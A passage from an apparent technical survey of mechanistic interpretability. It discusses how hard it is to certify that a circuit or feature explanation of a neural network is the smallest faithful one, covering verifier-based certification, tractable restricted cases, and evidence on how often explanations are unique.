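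Redundancy makes the search for blocking sets longer. If a network contains four faithful circuits that share no components, every blocking set must include a component from each, so it has at least four components. A search that stops at sets of three would find none and give a lower bound of zero. GPT-2 small has this problem to some degree. At a tolerance of 15%, its name-copying heads do not form a blocking set on their own, because other heads take over from them.

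### Checking a whole region of inputs

The neighbourhood of an image contains infinitely many inputs, so Hadad and colleagues check faithfulness there with a neural-network verifier. Given a network, a range of inputs and a description of a forbidden output, this program either proves that no input in the range leads to the forbidden output or finds one that does.

Checking faithfulness requires comparing two networks, so the researchers place a copy of the circuit beside the full model and feed the same input to both. They then use the verifier to check whether any input in the neighbourhood makes the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance.

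For example, a model might compute x + ReLU(x − 1.1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, while a circuit keeps only the first term, x. The two agree at x = 1, so a test on that input alone finds no error. Between 0.8 and 1.2, they differ by up to 0.1, so the circuit fails at a tolerance of 0.05, with x = 1.2 as a counterexample. It passes at a tolerance of 0.2, but bounding the two outputs separately would not prove this. The model's output ranges from 0.8 to 1.3 and the circuit's from 0.8 to 1.2, which allows a difference of 0.5. Because the combined network uses the same x on both sides, the verifier can cancel it and get the correct limit of 0.1.

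The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each neuron can output over the neighbourhood. If these are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and calculates tighter limits for each. Testing patches as well requires three copies of the model, where one supplies activations for the missing components, another supplies the correct output, and the third runs as the circuit.

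A verifier can easily run out of time trying to prove that a circuit is faithful, but proving that a set is blocking takes only one counterexample, which is an input and a patch on which the network without that set gives a wrong output. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network. Under a monotone test, ten disjoint blocking sets, each with its own counterexample, could therefore prove a lower bound of ten. Researchers could look for these counterexamples by trial and error in networks that are much too large for a verifier. A timeout leaves open whether a set is blocking, so it cannot count as evidence that it is.

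### Certified circuits in four image networks

The main experiments compare greedy pruning with two versions of Φ. The sampled version checks that the circuit is within tolerance on three images of the same class or, in the regression task, three inputs with similar accuracy. The certified version requires a proof for the entire neighbourhood of each image. Both set removed components to zero. The experiments covered at least 100 groups of images per network, and the verifier then checked how many of the sampled circuits were also faithful throughout the neighbourhoods.

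| Network | Components | Sampled: average size | Sampled: robust | Sampled: time | Certified: average size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
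| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

Hadad and colleagues also describe the MNIST network as having 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34. All the certified circuits were robust by construction, because each removal during pruning required a proof. The more informative results are that most sampled circuits failed and that certification made circuits only slightly larger on average.

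How often sampled circuits fail depends heavily on the test. In the main MNIST experiment, each pixel could change by 0.01, and the circuit's score for the correct digit had to stay within 2 of the model's. With pixel changes of 0.005, 46% of sampled circuits were robust, and with changes of 0.05 none were. Another version required only that the correct digit keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under that test, 73% of sampled circuits were robust, but the certified circuits were larger, averaging 12.0 neurons against 5.2 for the sampled ones.

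Larger neighbourhoods also show the verifier's limits. With pixel changes of 0.05, certified MNIST circuits had 28.8 neurons on average. But the test considers only the score for the correct digit, so the other nine output neurons make no difference and a circuit of 25 neurons is always faithful. The certified circuits therefore contained unnecessary neurons, probably because the verifier kept running out of time. Pruning took about 50 seconds per neuron, and the verifier's main search was limited to 45 seconds per test. A component that survives this pruning may be necessary, or the verifier may have failed to prove that it is not. Subset-minimality is not guaranteed in the second case.

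A separate experiment tested patches by running the circuit on a fixed image while the missing components took their values from any image in the neighbourhood. Of the MNIST circuits found by setting removed neurons to zero, 58% withstood all such patches, as did 56% of those found by setting them to averages. For the other networks, the figures ranged from 33% to 63%. These percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which were 31% of the CIFAR-10 cases.

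The certified MNIST circuits in this experiment averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for circuits patched with zeros and 19.2 for those patched with averages. They were smaller because activations from a nearly identical image are close to the neurons' normal ones, so removing a neuron has little effect. Halving the size of the neighbourhood reduced the average to 11.3. If the neighbourhood shrank to the original image, every patch would match the normal activation exactly and even the empty circuit would pass.

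The choice of patching domain therefore involves a trade-off. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that interaction effects in patching grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, which favours a small domain. But in a small domain, the components left out of the circuit still perform most of their usual function. A minimal circuit then contains only the neurons that must respond to slight changes in the image, which may be far fewer than the neurons that recognise the digit.

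### How often the lower bound was met

Hadad and colleagues tried the hitting-set algorithm only on the MNIST network, using 50 individual images. The test required circuits to simultaneously withstand small changes to the image and patches from a slightly larger neighbourhood. The search covered blocking sets of up to three neurons, at most 6,579 per image. It ran on 14 processors in parallel, with a limit of 30 seconds per test.

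No circuit from greedy pruning was smaller than the lower bound. In "some runs" the two sizes were equal, and some of the hitting sets were faithful. The researchers do not report how many runs this was, so the experiment does not show how often the method certifies a smallest circuit. They excluded one run in which the smallest circuit was empty because the model's output hardly changed within the neighbourhoods.

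If the test is monotone, the pruned circuit is the smallest in every run where its size matched the bound. But the MNIST network has three layers, so it does not meet the condition that would guarantee monotonicity unless its later neurons are constant over the patching domain. The test may still be monotone in practice. No circuit fell below its bound, but this is only weak evidence of monotonicity, because the bound and the pruned circuit also agree in the XOR network, where both are wrong. A better check would be to look for a faithful circuit that contains no member of some supposed blocking set. Finding one would prove that the test is not monotone, even if the circuit was larger than the bound.

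### How large a network the method can handle

Hadad and colleagues certified circuits in networks with up to 72 components, and computed hitting-set bounds for networks with up to 34. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described this approach as limited to small models, because verification is difficult to scale to modern transformers. The number of possible blocking sets also makes the search difficult. A search up to size three would cover about 498,000 sets for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and about 1.4 billion for its 2,041 edges.

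Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, certified a three-edge circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The model was the size of GPT-2 small, but Somani first changed it to make proofs easier, for example by removing the layers that rescale activations and replacing the relevant head's attention pattern with a short program. Exact calculations showed that the circuit chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that removing any one edge makes it wrong on 640 of them.

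This shows that the circuit is locally minimal, but it does not give a lower bound for the whole network, because Somani removed edges from the circuit and a blocking set has to break the full model. When Somani disabled the circuit's attention head and one other head in the full model, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts because it had another route to the answer. Those two heads are therefore not a blocking set under a test that tolerates 2% errors.

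Somani does not claim that three edges is the minimum. For a circuit this small, a direct search might determine whether it is, without blocking sets or a monotone test. The model has 144 attention heads and 12 other processing layers, so only 157 routes from input to output use fewer than three edges. These are the direct connection and one route through each head or layer.

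## Restricting models, inputs and candidates so that the check is feasible

The hardness results so far cover every possible network, input and circuit. A check may become feasible if it has to cover less, for example only linear models or only realistic inputs, but the certificate then does not apply to anything the restriction excludes.

The effects of such restrictions are clearest for explanations made of input features. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values fix the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give the example of an automatic system that rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If those two facts guarantee rejection regardless of the paper's content, they form a sufficient reason. Finding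 the smallest sufficient reason resembles finding the smallest circuit, with features in place of components.

### Linear models, trees and networks

A perceptron without hidden layers is a linear model with a single neuron, which here outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. Finding a smallest sufficient reason for such a model takes little more than sorting a list.

Suppose there are five features, each 0 or 1, and the threshold is 5. On the input below, the total is 6 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 11, so the output is 1.

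| Feature | Weight | Value | Gain from fixing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

With no features fixed, the lowest possible total is −7, reached when only features 2 and 5 are 1. Fixing feature 1 at its current value raises this minimum by 6, because the feature can no longer drop to 0. Fixing feature 5 does not raise it, because feature 5 already has the value that gives the lowest total. The minimum has to rise by 12 to reach the threshold. The two largest increases add up to only 11, so no two features are enough. The three largest add up to 15, so features 1, 2 and 3 form a smallest sufficient reason.

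Those few sums are enough to certify minimality because the gain from fixing a feature does not depend on which other features are fixed. In a network with hidden layers, the gain usually does depend on the other features, just as a friendship neuron is useless unless the circuit also keeps both friends.

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the branch for each result until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Checking a proposed sufficient reason is easy, because a computer only has to follow every branch consistent with the fixed values and see whether all the leaves it reaches give the same output. But Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists is NP-complete, even though people often consider decision trees easy to understand.

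The proof encodes the puzzle of guarding a building with as few guards as possible. Every room must either have a guard or be visible from a room that has one, and no chain of sight lines leads back to its starting room. The tree has one feature per room, which is 1 if the room has a guard. It checks the rooms in order until it finds one without a guard, then outputs 1 if any room overlooking it has a guard, and 0 otherwise. The rooms are ordered so that the tree has not yet tested the overlooking rooms. If every room has a guard, the output is 1. Fixing some of these guards guarantees that output exactly when they cover the whole building, so the size of the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest number of guards.

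For multi-layer perceptrons the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These networks can represent any logical formula, so even checking a proposed sufficient reason is coNP-complete. Limiting the number of layers does not help much, because the problem is already hard at a small fixed depth. Barceló and colleagues show, assuming a further conjecture, that networks with 6 layers are easier to explain than networks with 36, but their result concerns a different question, how few features one must flip to change the output.

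### Explaining one output or all of them

A sufficient reason for one output may not be sufficient for another. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) also studies global sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that determine the output on every input. The summary below combines its results with the earlier ones.

| Model | One output: check a set | One output: is there a set of at most k features? | Every output: check a set | Every output: is there a set of at most k features? |
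|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | Quick | NP-complete | Quick | Quick |
| Multi-layer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For trees and multi-layer networks, the global question is easier because only one set of features can be the answer. A feature matters if changing it alone changes the output on at least one input. A global sufficient reason must contain every feature that matters. These features are also sufficient, because if two inputs agree on all of them, changing the other features one at a time turns the first input into the second without changing the output. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the set of features that matter. For an image of 784 pixels, a neural-network verifier could find this set with 784 queries, one per pixel, though each query may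 take a long time.

Perceptrons show the opposite pattern. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers, the threshold is 30, and one feature has weight 1. That feature matters only if some selection of the other weights adds up to exactly 29. Finding out whether one does is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is hard only when the weights have many digits, so restricting their precision also helps. With 1,000 features and 8-bit weights, the totals span about 255,000 values, and a computer can quickly list the ones that occur.

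Combining models into an ensemble that decides by majority vote can remove these advantages. Three trees with 50 leaves each divide the inputs into at most 125,000 regions, which a computer can compare much as it would compare the leaves of one tree. Each further tree can multiply the number of regions by 50, so this soon becomes infeasible. With linear models, three are already too many. Suppose one perceptron votes 1 if a weighted total is at least 29, another votes 1 if the same total is at most 29, and a third always votes 0. The majority votes 1 only when the total is exactly 29, so finding out whether the output is ever 1 means solving subset-sum, and even checking a sufficient reason for a single output is hard.

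### Allowing a few errors

Strict sufficiency is often too demanding for images. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) note that changing a small region of an image can often change the prediction, so a sufficient reason must cover much of the image even when the object in it is small. They therefore define a weaker condition. A set of features is δ-relevant if the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ when those features keep their values and the others take random ones.

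Relaxing strict sufficiency to a claim about probability makes the exact problem harder, because the answer then depends on how many counterexamples there are, whereas a single counterexample refutes strict sufficiency. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. PP is the class of questions about whether most cases satisfy a condition, and NP^PP questions require choosing an object and then answering PP questions about it. NP^PP contains all of Σ₂ᵖ.

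Sampling removes most of the difficulty of counting. About 3,700 random inputs are enough to distinguish, with 99% confidence, a set of features that preserves the prediction at least 95% of the time from one that preserves it at most 90% of the time. Choosing the features remains hard even with this gap. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, where d is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. For 784 features and α = 0.1, this factor is about 400. The theorem concerns how the factor grows with d, not any single value of d, but it rules out almost any useful guarantee, because keeping every feature already gives a set at most d times too large.

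The proof relies on the fact that adding features can make a set less relevant. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat and a dog as "cat". Fixing the cat's pixels makes that label likely, but also fixing the dog's pixels makes it less likely. The tolerant test for sufficient reasons is therefore not monotone, unlike the strict test, so lower bounds based on blocking sets do not apply to it.

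### Which inputs the explanation must cover

Random values for the unfixed pixels produce many images that no camera would take. Allowing only realistic images avoids this, but Wäldchen and colleagues warn that it can hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a classifier meant to detect boats actually detects water. If every realistic image of a boat includes water, fixing the boat's pixels preserves the prediction, so the boat seems to be the reason for it. With unrestricted images, only fixing the water would preserve the prediction, which would reveal the fault.

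Restricting the inputs can also make the check harder. Simas describes a controller with two hazard sensors. The controller brakes when they read 00, steers at 01, and continues at 10 or 11. If all four readings can occur, the controller needs both sensors. If only 00 and 11 can occur, either sensor is enough, and someone has to choose between them. The argument about changing one feature at a time fails here, because going from 00 to 11 that way passes through 01 or 10, which never occur.

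When every combination of input values can occur, the smallest set of inputs that preserves a system's decisions is unique and consists of the inputs that can change a decision. Finding this set can still be hard, because confirming that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Approximating it is no easier, since no polynomial-time method can reliably distinguish systems that need one input from systems that need all of them, unless P = NP.

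If some combinations of input values cannot occur, and a Boolean circuit describes the ones that can, deciding whether k inputs are enough is Σ₂ᵖ-complete instead of coNP-complete, because one must choose a set of inputs and then check every pair of permitted combinations that agree on it. If the permitted combinations are few enough to list, checking a set is quick, and deciding whether k inputs are enough is NP-complete. A fast method can also find a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

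A small decision tree that classifies handwritten digits shows how much the choice of inputs matters. Simas divided each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four brightness levels, and trained a tree with 121 leaves, which classified 76.7% of held-out images correctly. The goal was to find the fewest blocks that determine the tree's predictions, right or wrong.

On the 510 distinct held-out inputs, the smallest explanation contains 11 blocks. If two inputs receive different predictions, the explanation must contain at least one of the blocks in which they differ, so the smallest explanation is again a minimum hitting set. After discarding redundant requirements, Simas had only 19 left and tried all 65,536 sets of blocks.

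Over all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, the smallest explanation has 15 blocks. The tree's structure made it possible to establish this without checking each input. Each leaf corresponds to a box, defined by a range of values for each block, and all inputs in a box get the same prediction. If two boxes have different predictions but their ranges overlap on every block in a proposed explanation, then some input from one box agrees with some input from the other on all those blocks, which refutes the explanation. The tree has 121 leaves, so there are at most 7,260 pairs to compare. For each of the four blocks that the larger explanation adds, Simas also provides two inputs that differ only in that block and get different predictions, which anyone can confirm by running the tree.

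Both answers are exact, but neither gives the size of the smallest explanation that works on all realistic handwriting, which is what a user wants to know. Some of the 4.3 billion inputs look nothing like handwriting, so fewer than 15 blocks may be enough in practice, while the 11-block explanation may fail on a new image. If the realistic inputs include the 510 held-out ones, the smallest explanation that works on all of the realistic inputs has between 11 and 15 blocks, because an explanation that works on a larger collection also works on any part of it. Narrowing that range would require a precise definition of realistic handwriting.

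Other kinds of structure can make an audit quick. If swapping inputs never changes the decision, only the number of inputs at each level matters. For 16 blocks with four levels each, there are 969 such counts instead of 4.3 billion combinations. However, the resulting explanation is not very informative, because when every combination can occur, symmetry implies that either all the inputs matter or none do. A decision rule may also split into small, overlapping groups of inputs arranged like a tree. A computer can then check one group at a time, and the work grows exponentially only with the size of the groups.

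Someone has to find such a structure and prove that the model has it, and Simas's running times do not include this work. Failing to find one does not refute an explanation. An audit can end with a certificate, a conflicting pair of inputs, or no verdict.

### Ranking explanations by plausibility

Another option is to restrict or rank the explanations. Computer scientists have studied this as abduction, the task of finding hypotheses that account for a set of observations, as in medical diagnosis. If each hypothesis explains certain observations, the smallest explanation is the smallest set of hypotheses that together explain all the observations, and finding it is NP-hard.

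In 1991, Tom Bylander and colleagues identified conditions under which finding a most plausible explanation is easy. Adding a hypothesis must never undo what the others explain, no two hypotheses may be incompatible, and no two may be equally plausible. The researchers count one explanation as more plausible than another if each of its hypotheses can be paired with a separate hypothesis in the other that is no more plausible, and it has fewer hypotheses or a strictly more plausible one in some pair. Their method starts with all the hypotheses and goes through them from least to most plausible, discarding each one if the remaining ones still explain everything.

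Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. Flu would explain the fever and the cough, an allergy would explain the rash, and measles would explain all three. A doctor considers flu the most plausible and measles the least. The method discards measles and then has to keep both the allergy and the flu. No explanation is more plausible than this pair, because every other explanation includes measles. But measles alone is a smaller explanation, so the method doesn't guarantee that the explanation it finds is the smallest.

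The method prunes components greedily, from the least to the most plausible. If the faithfulness test is monotone, a single pass gives a circuit that no other faithful circuit beats under that plausibility ranking. The result depends heavily on the ranking. In the earlier example, where either one attention head or a chain of 40 others can produce a behaviour, ranking the single head as least plausible means that it is pruned first and the certified circuit has 40 heads.

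The conditions are also easy to violate. If some hypotheses are incompatible, finding any explanation at all becomes NP-hard, because pairs such as "x is true" and "x is false" can encode the variables of a SAT problem. *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable* extends an observation of Bylander and colleagues to knowledge expressed in logic. It concludes that abduction is essentially tractable only if the language cannot express both causal links and conflicts between hypotheses, which excludes every nontrivial case.

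Nordh and Zanuttini (2005) similarly showed in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard* that, if P ≠ NP, the only languages that allow fast abduction in their setting are "affine of width 2". The basic statements in such a language can fix the value of one variable, or make two variables always equal or always opposite. They can express that flu and fever always occur together, but not that flu and measles are two possible causes of fever.

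Neural networks can also violate the conditions, because adding a component can undo the effect of the others. The added component may cancel another, as in the XOR network, or inhibit the behavior that the others produce.

Cognitive science faces a similar problem, because it infers hidden mental processes from behaviour. Patricia Rich and colleagues proved in 2021 that inferring which capacities could plausibly have produced a set of observed behaviours is intractable in general, even in an idealised model. Requiring plausibility in general is therefore not enough to make the search easy. More specific assumptions can help, for example that only a few background variables affect the conclusion and the rest can take any value.

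### Explanations that people can understand

Interpretability researchers might reasonably restrict the candidates to explanations that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a relevant conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important about the behaviour of a certain class of intelligent systems, and in its weak form, they can understand most of it. The conjecture fails if networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which people could not grasp even with good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but they give no arguments that it is and do not define the class of systems.

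Even if the conjecture is true, it does little to make minimality easier to check. It implies that an understandable explanation exists, but the smallest explanation might still be one that nobody can understand. There are also far too many understandable explanations to search. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ texts of 100 words, and an enormous number would remain even if only a tiny fraction made sense. The strong form makes the search even harder, because it allows people ample time and memory aids, so an understandable explanation could be very long.

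A more useful restriction comes from the same paper, in which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. Requiring this would exclude a one-line addition program as an explanation of a network that adds using a lookup table, and a checker could test an explanation one layer at a time. But taken literally, the requirement would also exclude a shorter explanation that correctly summarises several layers in a single step.

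### Networks trained to have small circuits

Developers can also train a network to have a convenient structure. Gao and colleagues did this by training language models in which most weights are zero. Their 9-edge circuit for closing quotation marks has only 512 subsets, so a computer could easily check whether it is subset-minimal.

Ruling out smaller circuits elsewhere in the network can be hard even when the network is sparse. With 1,000 people and 10,000 friendships, the friendship network from the hardness proofs has only about 0.3% of the possible connections between adjacent layers. It is still hard to analyse because its output neuron receives a signal from every friendship neuron, so any selection of friendships might form a circuit.

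Limiting how many connections each neuron has would help much more. Under zero ablation, a neuron with no path to the output within the circuit has no effect, so the smallest circuit never contains one. A checker therefore needs to consider only groups of neurons that are connected to the output. If no neuron has more than d connections, there are at most about (2.72d)^k such groups of k neurons, however large the network is. For d = 4 and k = 8, that is about 200 million, which a computer can test on a short list of inputs. Without the limit, a network of 1,000 neurons has about 2 × 10¹⁹ groups of eight. The limit makes checking a local claim that a circuit is the smallest fixed-parameter tractable, with circuit size as the parameter that must stay small.

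Language models do not naturally satisfy this limit. Their layers pass information through a shared set of channels, and one channel can have many connections even if most of the model's weights are zero. Enforcing the limit might also make a model less capable. Gao and colleagues already found that greater sparsity reduces capability somewhat, and they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

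A certificate for a sparse model also applies only to that model. To use it as evidence about an ordinary model with the same abilities, someone would have to show that the two compute their answers in the same way. Training might have led the sparse model to a different algorithm because the ordinary model's algorithm needed too many connections.

### Smallest among those admitted

Restricting the candidates certifies only that an explanation is the smallest among those admitted. Its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest explanation overall, since a smaller one may exist outside the admitted set. Restricting the inputs instead gives a lower bound, as with local and global claims about circuits. For the digit classifier, the minimum of 11 blocks on the held-out inputs means that an explanation covering all 4.3 billion inputs needs at least 11, but the 11-block explanation itself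 is not guaranteed to hold on all of them. Restricting the model gives bounds that apply only to models in the restricted class.

How we can confirm a restriction also depends on what it restricts. Anyone can inspect a model to confirm that it is a decision tree or that no neuron has more than four connections. A restriction on inputs is a prediction about how people will use the model, but developers can sometimes enforce it. Simas gives the example of two inputs that report a machine's commanded mode and its confirmed mode, with an interlock that keeps them in agreement. Software could similarly refuse any input that a certificate does not cover. This would make the certificate reliable, but the system would sometimes give no answer.

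A claim that only certain explanations are plausible is harder to support, because nobody has checked the excluded ones. Researchers could build networks with known mechanisms and see whether the restriction admits them. They could also search small trained networks exhaustively without the restriction. A smaller faithful circuit outside the admitted set would show that the restriction is unsafe for that network. Finding none in many networks would support the restriction, though mostly for networks of similar size and training. It would also matter whether researchers chose the restriction before knowing which explanation it would favour.

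Wäldchen and colleagues argue that simple limits on depth or weight size are not enough, because networks within those limits can still encode the hard cases. A useful restriction would have to reflect the structure of the training data, which they considered too poorly understood in 2021 to base a restriction on.

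## Whether there is only one smallest explanation

A proof that no faithful circuit is smaller than a given one does not rule out another of the same size. A proof by Hadad and colleagues uses a small network that has two smallest circuits. For inputs x between 0 and 1, its hidden neurons compute v₁ = v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, and its output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃, which equals x. If removed neurons are set to zero, {v₁} and {v₃} each output exactly x, so both are smallest circuits. The choice between them matters below that range. At x = −1, the model and {v₃} output −1, but {v₁} outputs 0.

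An explanation can fail to be unique in three ways. Several circuits may tie for smallest. Even if only one circuit is smallest, several accounts of what its parts compute may fit it. And a researcher who starts from an algorithm may find several places in the network that seem to run it.

A smallest faithful circuit is unique if every other circuit of the same size is unfaithful. Under a monotone test, blocking sets can prove this. In the earlier example, a circuit is faithful if it contains d and either a or both b and c. Three tests proved that {a, d} is a smallest circuit but did not rule out {b, d}. {b, d} fails a fourth test, so {a, d} is the only smallest circuit. When all combinations of input features can occur, the smallest set of features that determines every output is always unique, so it needs no such check.

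### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call a behaviour "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it has only one valid explanation under fixed criteria. To find out whether this ever happens, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each network reads two bits, has two small hidden layers and learns a logic gate such as XOR.

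They searched in two directions. The first search started from circuits. They ran each candidate alone, kept those that always gave the right answer, and looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate. The second started from algorithms. They took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that hold its intermediate results. They tested each location with an interchange intervention, which copies the activations there from a run on one input into a run on another. They then checked whether the output matched what the formula gives when the corresponding intermediate result is swapped in the same way.

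The table gives the counts for one XOR network with three neurons in each hidden layer.

| Question | Count |
|---|---|
| How many circuits compute XOR perfectly? | 85 |
| How many readings do these circuits have? | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| In how many places can two candidate formulas be located? | 159, including some for each formula |

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanations. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for an algorithm.

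Changes to training altered the number of explanations but did not bring it close to one. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but each circuit had so many more readings that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Unbalanced training data led to more circuits, each with fewer readings. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

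The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, is a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209.

These counts include perfect circuits of many sizes, not just the smallest. The six-component XOR network from earlier has 16 faithful circuits but only one smallest. Méloux and colleagues write that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate. Their question is a fair objection to treating the smallest circuit as the true one, but it doesn't show how often circuits tie for smallest.

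### Why one circuit has so many readings

Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of a single circuit in another XOR network. One source of the different readings is the choice of cut-off that turns an activation into a 0 or a 1. Some neurons in the first layer have three levels of activity, which fall as the number of input bits that are on rises from zero to two. Such a neuron computes NAND (1 unless both bits are on) if the cut-off is low, and NOR (1 only if both are off) if it is high.

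The other reason more than one explanation can fit is that some combinations of values never occur. Suppose one neuron is labelled NAND and its neighbour NOR. Whenever NOR is 1, NAND is 1 too. A later neuron that is on exactly when NAND is on fits both "NAND" and "NAND or NOR", because the two labels differ only when NOR is 1 and NAND is 0, which never happens.

The 24 readings fall into six groups by their cut-offs, and each group turns activations into bits in a different way. Readings in the same group assign every neuron the same bit on every input, so the totals in the thousands probably exaggerate how much the explanations differ. A preference for short formulas would remove some of the duplicates, by choosing "NAND" over "NAND or NOR", but it would not determine where to put the cut-off. Which formula is shorter can also depend on the description language.

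### One algorithm in several places

The researchers tried 56 XOR formulas in the same network, and 4 passed the interchange test, at 12 locations in total. For "A or B, but not both", either of two neurons in the first layer could be the one that holds "A or B".

Those searches allowed only simple translations between activations and an algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that a translation always exists between a network and an algorithm if it can be complicated enough. In its experiments, increasingly flexible translations made algorithms appear to fit even networks that could not do the task. A flexible translation can itself perform computation that is then described as the network's. A fair measure of an explanation's size should therefore include the translation, just as the description length of a sparse autoencoder should include its dictionary.

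### Alternatives in pretrained language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John, penalizing the reuse of edges from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose correctly every time and shared only 96 edges.

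If the test requires only 85% accuracy, these two circuits are hundreds of times larger than necessary. Twenty circuits found in this way had 11 edges in common, and a search among those 11 found a three-edge circuit that is right 86.7% of the time. The low overlap between the two large circuits is therefore weak evidence about whether several circuits tie for the smallest.

Chen and colleagues argue that there is no essential core either, because removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves its accuracy at 99.8% or more. But when they forbade all three edges, the search found no good circuit for the whole task, and accuracy averaged 52%, about the level of guessing. The search did find good circuits when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. The evidence rules out a single essential edge, but every good circuit for the whole task may still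 need at least one edge from a small set.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a different kind of claim, that a particular group of neurons controls an answer. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their activations from a question about the first step alone. Across three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting 12 random neurons never did.

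Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead over the intermediate one, and in 4 of the 13 where it had a large lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data and calls the finding exploratory.

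Simple arithmetic would produce this pattern. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so suppose that each of the 12 reduces the right answer's lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons reverse it, and the group contains three sets of four with no neurons in common. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. The number of alternatives may therefore reflect the size of the lead more than how the model stores the answer.

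There can also be several ways to change an answer when only one circuit produces it. For example, if one neuron passes its result to a second and the behaviour needs both, a researcher can break the behaviour at either neuron. The subsets that Yavuz found are closer to blocking sets than to circuits, and they are minimal only among the 12 chosen neurons.

### Stable sizes and unstable parts

A circuit's size can be reproducible even if its components are not. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of training their proof-writing transformers by the size of the resulting circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or changed how they represented attention heads. But claims about which components two models share were fragile. The apparent agreement between the attention heads of the ordinary and the sparse model came mostly from the tie-breaking rule. The overlap between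 the two models' groups of connections was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what random selection would give. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the extraction rule, threshold, tie-breaking rule and a random baseline with every claim about a circuit.

Researchers disagree about whether circuits with different parts do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 75 circuits extracted from five models that had to copy sequences of rare or common words. The circuits' distinctive edges worked about as well for other word frequencies, even though the circuits looked specialised for frequency. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits.

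Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2's circuits for choosing a name. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings from published software, and 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges, and the circuits' behavior was almost uncorrelated.

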